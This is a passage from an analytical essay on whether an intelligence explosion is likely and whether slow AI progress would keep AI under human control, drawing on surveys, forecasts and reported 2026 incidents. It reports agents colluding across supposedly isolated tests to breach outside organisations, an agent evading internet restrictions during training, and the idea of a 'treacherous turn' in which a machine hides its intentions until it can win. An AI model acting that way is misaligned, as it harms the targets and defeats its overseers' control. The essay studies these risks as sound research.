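Cotra thinks METR's doubling implies a far greater speed-up for the researchers. AI progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training, and only software has accelerated. If software accounted for a share *s* of the earlier progress, it must now advance 1 + 1/*s* times as fast for total progress to double. That is three times as fast if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if *s* is two-thirds, matching Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

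Software research needs both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine in the simplest standard way, which makes research output proportional to the square root of labour. Making research two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She therefore estimates a multiplier on effective labour of roughly ten today, in the strict sense that it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside.

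The calculation is clear and its first step is sound, but its later steps depend on the supply of chips. If Anthropic also had three times as many chips for experiments as its old trend would have given it, a threefold gain in labour would have the same effect as a ninefold gain without the extra chips. METR excluded faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments, which are a different use of chips.

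Cotra notes that her figure agrees surprisingly well with the employees' estimate of 12. The agreement is weak evidence, because METR gives the employees' estimates little weight and Cotra thinks the true figure could plausibly be well above or below ten.

Her argument also bears on the dispute about whether labour can replace chips. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the earlier example, no amount of extra labour could more than double research output, so AI could not have made software research 2.5 times as fast by adding labour alone. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, then either labour can replace chips better than the pessimistic estimates imply, or AI has also made experiments more productive. Either would support the case for a software explosion by weakening the objection from bottlenecks at the present level of AI, though the bottleneck could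 still become tighter later.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra writes in her essay's subtitle that, if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The condition and the word "naive" are warranted, because a forecast like this claims both that AI is speeding up AI research and that each speed-up causes another. An explosion in the mathematical sense would also require the process to continue without limit.

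METR's assessment gives good but incomplete support to the claim that AI is speeding up research. Its evidence comes from one company and covers tasks with checkable answers, and most of the evidence about causes is secret. If the claim is true, it matters even without any further acceleration, because machines that would have taken five years to cross the range of human techne at the old pace would take two and a half years at the new one.

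It is much less certain whether the speed-up compounds. METR's 1.9 is the ratio between two average rates, so it could reflect either a single improvement, such as the spread of good coding agents through the company in late 2025, or a pace that is still rising. There are some signs of a rising pace. METR saw evidence that certain growth rates had recently increased again, and it thinks AI is responsible for more of the acceleration now than in late 2025. But Cotra's point about easy ideas also weakens the case for compounding, since researchers might need a little more help from AI every month just to keep the pace where it is.

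A small calculation shows how much depends on what happens next. Let one year's worth of progress at the old pace be enough to double the pace again. Anthropic, now at twice the old pace, would get there in six months. The later doublings could require the same amount of progress each time, or more:

| Progress needed for each further doubling of the pace, compared with the last | Progress in the first 12 months, in years at the old pace | Later |
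|---|---|---|
| The same | no limit | infinite after 12 months |
| Half as much again | 3.5 years | infinite after 24 months |
| Twice as much | 3 years | the pace doubles every six months |
| Three times as much | 3 years | each doubling takes half as long again as the last |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Progress explodes within a year only under the assumption in the first row. In the other rows, Anthropic would make three or three and a half years of progress in that year. That would be a lot for companies and governments to absorb, but it probably wouldn't produce superintelligence. Finding out which row is closest to the truth would require comparing a second doubling of the pace with the first, and Anthropic has recorded at most one doubling.

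METR looked for obstacles that might prevent further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of ideas, chips or data, and found no evidence of a significant one. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. A 12-month outlook also gives less support to predictions of rapid acceleration as the pace rises. At ten times the old pace, 12 months would contain ten years of progress, and obstacles that nobody expected before the mid-2030s could appear within the year.

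Ord's analysis implies that no company's records can show the compounding would continue without limit. But Cotra's forecast requires only several more doublings of the pace in quick succession, before chips, data or the physics of computing slow the growth.

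## Does a slow transition mean that AI can be controlled?

A slow transition would make AI easier to control, but all it guarantees is time. Jebari and Lundborg infer from their constraints on an intelligence explosion that "AI could be controlled by human organizations". That follows only if four other things are true:

1. Organisations notice when an AI system becomes dangerous.
2. They are willing to stop it.
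3. They are able to stop it.
4. They do not meanwhile give up control in steps too small to provoke resistance.

Climate change shows that time alone achieves little. Scientists gave governments clear warnings in the 1980s, but the world emits more carbon dioxide each year now than it did then. Controlling a superintelligence could be harder, because it might try to outwit the people controlling it.

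If each of the four conditions for control had an independent 80% chance of being true, all four would be true only 41% of the time. The same calculation makes a fast catastrophe look unlikely too. Luuk lists six conditions for one, including that a superintelligent agent exists, has or quickly acquires the knowledge it needs, quickly turns that knowledge into control over something dangerous, and then misuses it. With the same odds for each condition, all six would be true 26% of the time. Either side can make the other's scenario look unlikely by dividing it into more steps, so each condition needs its own evidence.

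### How slow is slow enough?

Jebari and Lundborg contrast a prolonged transition with an explosive one, but Bostrom's moderate takeoff lies between the two. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, argued in November 2026 that rapid, steady progress might be just as dangerous as an explosion. He says that in three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. He expects the present pace to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

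Whether that is slow depends on how quickly organisations respond. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal, longer than the five years that machines needed to cross the human range of techne in the earlier example. A five-year transition might therefore be fast for a legislature, though slow for a company that can switch off a model in an afternoon.

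Smith also doubts that slowing AI down would help much. Halving the pace roughly doubles the time that remains, so it might move a dangerous threshold from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt could prevent an intelligence explosion, and that a halt is impossible. But he accepts that extra years might let safety research catch up if progress is steady. His pessimism therefore applies mainly if there is an explosion. If Jebari and Lundborg are right that there won't be one, slowing down is worthwhile.

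People can also overestimate how much time they have. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued that there was "still plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe, because no evidence suggested that AI agents could do AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. A year later, the agents in the shadow evaluations still failed as researchers, but they did the engineering for two research projects without help, so Brookings' reason for patience no longer held.

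### When one project gets ahead

The clearest benefit of a slow transition is that it makes a single winner less likely. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. Whether anyone gains such an advantage depends on the leader's head start and the speed of the takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the first project probably finishes before the second begins, whereas in a slow one several projects can develop side by side without any getting far enough ahead.

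Suppose that the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival and that both improve at the same rate:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

At the slowest of these rates, the leader would be only a fifth more capable than the runner-up, and rivals and governments could combine against it, but at the fastest they would have no chance. However, control depends on how quickly machines improve once they are already powerful, and that could be fast even if they cross the human range slowly.

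A country or group with a large lead doesn't always use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not conquer the world. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might show less restraint, because it might not share people's fear of the risks or their need to persuade each other to act.

A company or government with an obedient superintelligence could also gain a decisive strategic advantage. Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion would then be true, since a human organisation would control the AI, but everyone else might permanently lose control of their future. Preventing a single winner doesn't guarantee that people stay in charge. Many AI systems could keep each other in check for centuries without any of them needing humans.

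### Power rather than intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed case that people can keep control of AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect it to transform society over decades, and think people can control it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

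Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about power more than intelligence. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram in their essay that contrasts two views of how capable AI might lead to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence assume that more capable models will be more powerful, and look for ways to keep control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that capability automatically brings power. They look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation, which determine what a capable system may do. This is close to Jebari and Lundborg's view that a mind needs techne, with the addition that people can refuse to supply it.

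Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns how slowly people adopt new technology. Electricity did not visibly raise productivity until nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers had to make each version safe before they could let it learn on harder roads. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

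These are good reasons to expect the economy to change slowly on average, but individual companies can still change suddenly. Smith cites research on electrification which found that once a technology becomes worth adopting, the local gains are soon complete. One careless bank or power company might be enough to cause a disaster.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so rapid progress in the laboratory is less worrying than it looks. Even a self-improving system would face external limits, such as regulation and the time organisations take to change. They also think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this is not especially hard. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement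 happens. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace, largely because of AI, makes that concession more important.

Luuk gives some numerical support to the idea of external limits. He defines control as the set of actions that an agent can carry out with its permissions and tools. In his simulation of digital work, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible discoveries required slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The delay affected the highly intelligent agent more because it wasted little time otherwise. But the simulated agents have to wait for authorisation and cannot deceive the official who grants it or find a way round it, so the simulation does not address the central question of whether a real superintelligence could.

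Organisations can also use AI to raise their own techne. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human ability has always depended on tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI. They predict that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters for control because operators are not in control of a machine that can talk them out of switching it off. That prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests, so the prediction may still be true as worded.

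Another critic, oliviahelens, objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they are recommending a way of treating AI, not classifying it. They also limit their claims to a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but not superintelligent, and write that they do not know what comes afterwards. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. Jebari and Lundborg can't limit their claims in this way, because their conclusion is meant to hold even if machine techne surpasses human techne.

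### Chances to stop

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct an argument they call "checkpoints for intervention". Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. Each step gives them an opportunity to intervene. In the psychologist Steven Pinker's shorter version, the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one.

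Swoboda and colleagues see little value in checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. By Bostrom's definition, such a machine would be much better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, copy itself to other computers and prepare for attempts to shut it down. Swoboda and colleagues go rather quickly from intelligence to power here. A new superintelligence would begin with whatever access its makers had given it, and Jebari and Lundborg would say that it still had to acquire the techne to do these things. But most of these actions are digital and require little equipment.

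The checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. To use it, people must recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to prevent it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people will do either. Models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI laboratory joined.

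Slow progress helps people recognise danger because they can study each model before a slightly better one arrives. But it may also make cooperation harder, because there is no obvious point at which to stop. If each new model is 5% more capable than the last, no single release stands out as the one to ban, but after fifty releases the models are about eleven times as capable.

### Losing control by small steps

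Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control even if AI advances gradually and no machine tries to seize power. Economies and governments now serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they depend on people's work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers. A government that got its taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to care what its citizens want.

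Competition would drive much of this. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide. People might want the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies that gain from replacing them can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but decide very little, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to meet their basic needs.

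Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route to disaster. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The usual "decisive" hypothesis is that the catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In her example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, false information has made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are used to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Institutions break down in this scenario, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, they might appear to thrive while they stop serving people.

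A slow transition does not protect people from either outcome. It may even make them more likely to accept a loss of control that they would have fought if it had happened in a week. Either outcome could also happen without a company losing control of its own AI. Jebari and Lundborg promise control by organisations, which is not the same as control by humanity, because most people could lose their jobs and their influence even if every company's machines were perfectly obedient.

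This also weakens the hope that organisations will use AI to raise their own techne. A regulator with AI inspectors can examine many more companies, but after a few years its staff may be unable to inspect anything without them. Kulveit and colleagues, like the AI researcher Paul Christiano, worry that AI labour could become too fast and complex for people to oversee. Organisations can reduce this danger by keeping people who can check the machines' work and overrule it. Airlines, for example, still train pilots to fly without the autopilot. But such training costs money, and competition would pressure companies to cut it.

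In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that both gradual scenarios show a society heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back, such as political movements against AI. He cites the historian of war Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The criticism is slightly overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues explain why opposition might fail. But their explanation does not show that it probably will. People could strike, vote or boycott long before they lost the power to do so.

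Opposition would not necessarily make the transition safer. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change caused by the expectation of superintelligence, whether or not the machine ever arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, a government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack it or abandon its own safety rules. A slow transition gives people more time to control AI, but it also leaves more time for such conflicts.

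Research on existential risk has paid little attention to such behaviour. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that few considered infrastructure, society's ability to act or the power of large technology companies. They searched for papers in September 2024, so the review leaves out later work such as *Gradual Disempowerment*. Bareis and colleagues see this gap as a weakness in predictions of uncontrollable AI, but it is just as much a problem for Jebari and Lundborg's optimistic conclusion, which depends on how organisations behave.

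### What AI companies did in 2026

The incidents of 2026 provide some direct evidence about that behaviour. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

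The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. In another case, OpenAI learned only weeks later that its agents had gained access to a Medicare portal. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. All three cases count against the assumption that organisations notice trouble promptly. Noticing it is difficult partly because agents produce so much material. A person who read one of the agents' messages or files every minute would need 29 working weeks to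 get through 70,000, so companies will probably have to use AI to monitor their agents.

None of these systems was serving customers when it caused trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent tools and internet access is already a kind of deployment. But then dangerous deployment can happen inside a company, before customers or regulators have seen the system, and the slow spread of AI through the economy does not protect against it.

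OpenAI did notice one problem before release. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, and OpenAI shelved the release planned for October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). This is the year's best example of control, because the company gave up a new product over the fault.

Both companies also stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during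 training. OpenAI stopped that run and soon paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). It said it would not resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses are good evidence that companies can stop today's systems, at least while the systems run on the companies' own computers. Stopping something that has already escaped is harder. In one case, harmful software from one of Anthropic's models ran on 15 outside systems. The pauses also suggest that companies are more willing to stop than they were in 2023. But most of the pauses were short, and the companies were reacting to their own incidents, so the pauses do not show that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong, or stay stopped for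 years while its competitors continued.

Anthropic's written policy is evidence against such willingness. In February 2026 the company removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026). The reasoning is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But it is a problem for anyone who relies on a slow transition, because slow growth protects against a decisive strategic advantage by keeping rivals close together, which leaves no company with much of a lead to give up.

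The incidents are weaker evidence about gradual loss of control, but they suggest one way it could happen. The more work a company gives to AI, the more disruptive a pause becomes. By Anthropic's own count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. OpenAI could still accept the disruption of stopping tool use by its best models in September 2026, but a company whose AI did nearly all of its research would have to halt almost all of that work.

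Even a perfect record of containing incidents could not show that people would control a superintelligence. The record is short and includes only the incidents that somebody discovered. If companies had contained ten incidents out of ten, the true rate of failure could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate ten successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The agents of 2026 were also much weaker than the machines that people fear. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak because resistance would fail, and resists only once it expects to win. In that case, its owners could learn little about what it would do later from its good behaviour while it was weak.

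The same incidents can't show that a superintelligence would escape, either. The agents broke out of tests whose designers had underestimated them, and designers can learn from that. A better indication would be the time between an agent's first unauthorised action and its owner's discovery of it. If that time shrinks as models become more capable, organisations are raising their techne fast enough to keep up, at least with machines that are not yet good at hiding.

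## What experts believe, and how much it counts

AI researchers disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. In the largest surveys, the typical respondent gives the argument for one roughly even odds of being right, and gives AI a 5% or 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly permanent. Most of these answers predate the AI systems of 2026.

### Surveys of AI researchers

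Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers took, 15% of those invited. They judged how likely this argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct": if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including in AI, and in less than five years this feedback could make that progress more than ten times as fast.

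Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, reports that 53% thought an explosion at least 50% likely. That is slightly too strong. The median answer was a band, "even chance (41–60%)", so the 53% presumably includes people who would have put the odds at 45%. People may also find it easier to accept an argument they have just read than to make the same forecast themselves. Other questions asked what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers:

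| Median probability, 2023 | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an explosion overall but thought it a real possibility. The answers had barely changed since the 2016 survey, in which researchers saw explosive progress as "possible but improbable", according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). These answers fit a takeoff of years or decades better than one of months, which favours Jebari and Lundborg. But the survey measures takeoff from the point when machines beat people at every task, including surgery and wiring a house. An explosion might begin years earlier, once AI can do AI research.

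AI Impacts also asked about extinction, using three versions of the question. A separate forecasting tournament put a narrower question to AI experts and to superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events:

| Respondents | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
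| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same outcome, with no time limit or stated cause | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

Each researcher saw only one of the three versions, but according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone also answered a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, and the median answer was again 5%.

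In 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 5% when the question named no cause and 10% when it named loss of control. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The mismatch is partly because people answer in round numbers. When the question named loss of control, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 47% when it named no cause. That small difference, which could be chance, was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

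Because respondents tend to give round numbers, the median also exaggerates the rise in concern since then. In September 2026 AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which uses answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the response rate was 10%, and the median for the general extinction question had doubled to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. But across all three versions of the extinction question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% in 2023 to 51%.

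When the same researchers were asked which pace of global AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so it is hard to tell how far opinion has moved.

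### Forecasters, sceptics and the worried

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

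The panel also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. In 2022, superforecasters were far less worried about extinction than AI experts were, yet the superforecasters on this panel expect faster progress than its experts do. If the two groups of superforecasters think alike, their lower concern can't come only from expecting AI to progress slowly.

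Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising earlier results from the panel, contrasts its long timelines with industry leaders' predictions of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. He also says the experts gave a rapid scenario by 2030 a 23% chance. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, explains why that wording is wrong, and the institute has since corrected it. The average expert expected 23% of the panellists to say in 2030 that rapid progress was the best description of events. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still have answered 25% if she expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid.

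The institute has also tried to get the two sides to change each other's minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with 22 participants. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts most. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

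The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried participants a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm in that time, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Severe harm is a broader category than existential catastrophe, but the narrower gap suggests that the groups disagreed largely about how soon powerful AI could do such harm, which is similar to Jebari and Lundborg's disagreement with Bostrom.

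### Warnings and objections in September 2026

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a paper that more than 20 researchers published on 28 September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, attributes the same paper to a Cambridge University programme.

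Some AI pioneers argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more. They say "preliminary evidence" suggests that the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they consider an explosion far from certain, since obstacles such as a shortage of computing power or slow training runs could prevent one. They want governments to act before an explosion starts by placing auditors inside AI companies, preparing ways to shut down risky experiments and possibly setting a speed limit on the growth of capabilities.

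The paper therefore supports Bostrom's claim that the possibility deserves serious study, but not Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction. It also relies on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures for how much research their systems do, so it is less independent of the companies' records than its author list might suggest.

Paul Christiano's warning is notable because he used to be more optimistic. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that Christiano thought runaway self-improvement was possible but a slow ramp-up was more likely, with AI gradually becoming more useful for AI research. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (10 September 2026) reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce that risk.

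A change of mind like this is better evidence than another warning from someone who has always been worried. But Christiano's statement is about control, and he could still expect progress to be gradual. He may think that the gradual period is almost over, or that companies have used it badly.

Other experts remain unconvinced. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). If he is right, an intelligence explosion won't happen until there is a better method, but he does not deny that machines could reach human level another way.

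Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, makes an objection closer to Jebari and Lundborg's. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. The system would then rely on human techne, but that person would still have to get Xing's steps right.

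In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. This is a fair complaint about extinction forecasts that give no date or mechanism. But anyone with the right data can test whether AI speeds up AI research, as METR later tried to do at Anthropic.

### How reliable are the answers?

The response rate was 15%, so the results could be substantially biased. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by paying participants and saying little about the subject in the invitation, and they found that most groups responded at similar rates. If the share inclined to accept the explosion argument were ten percentage points lower among the researchers who did not respond, the true share would be about 45% instead of 53%, which would hardly change the overall picture. The large number of respondents improves accuracy less than one might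 expect, because they read the same papers and news and may therefore make the same errors. If the correlation between any two respondents' errors were only 0.1, the average of 2,778 answers would be no more accurate than that of ten independent ones.

The wording of questions is a bigger problem. In 2023 researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. Researchers who named the year when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Definitions vary just as much between surveys. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts who rated 18 of 24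 risks as more than 10% likely to be catastrophic by 2030, but losses of over $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe.

The forecasts have also lagged behind events. Researchers' estimate of when high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later and 2042 in December 2024. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, so repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers were slow to learn from recent progress. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. Three years later, as Noah Smith noted, AI was solving problems that human mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

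Experts have not always been too cautious. Researchers later pushed back their forecasts for 15 of the 18 milestones in the 2016 survey. Progress can also be steady and still faster than people expected, so underestimating its pace isn't the same as underestimating its acceleration. However, the December 2024 answers predate the entire year of Anthropic models in which METR found that the pace had doubled.

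Staff at AI companies know more about their own models than outsiders do, but many also have money or a career at stake. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff may have had better information, or more reason to believe that their work would change the world, and the interviews can't separate the two. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", so people who took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented.

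The AI Impacts surveys have the opposite bias. They sample researchers who publish, and leading companies publish less than they used to, so the people who know most about current systems are probably underrepresented. Academics also have a stake in the answer, since a professor who has spent a career on another approach has a reason to doubt that language models will succeed.

### Agreement as evidence for a premise

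Expert agreement is good evidence when experts have made many similar judgements and found out which were right. A meteorologist learns every morning whether yesterday's forecast was correct. AI researchers get similar feedback on whether a training method works, but nobody has had feedback on forecasts of human extinction. Their opinion is therefore stronger evidence for premises about how AI training works than for premises about extinction.

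AI researchers' opinions count most on the premise that machines can exceed human intelligence. If nearly all of them accepted it, that would be good evidence that specialists know of no technical obstacle, though not that there is no undiscovered one. They have no special authority on whether intelligence brings power. That premise also concerns laboratories, armies and governments, so a microbiologist such as Xing, or a historian who studies how weak groups have gained power, may know more about it than someone who trains language models.

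The explosion premise lies between these two. Researchers can judge from experience whether they are running out of ideas or waiting for chips, which is useful because the statistical estimates of returns to research are so uncertain. But if they base their opinions on the same published estimates, using both counts the evidence twice.

Expert agreement cannot make an invalid argument valid. Even if every AI researcher accepted Chalmers's proportionality thesis, Thorstad would still be right that the Turing example does not establish it. If philosophers who had examined the argument agreed with it, an outsider would have some reason to think it contained no simple equivocation between intelligence and techne, but one clear counterexample would outweigh their agreement.
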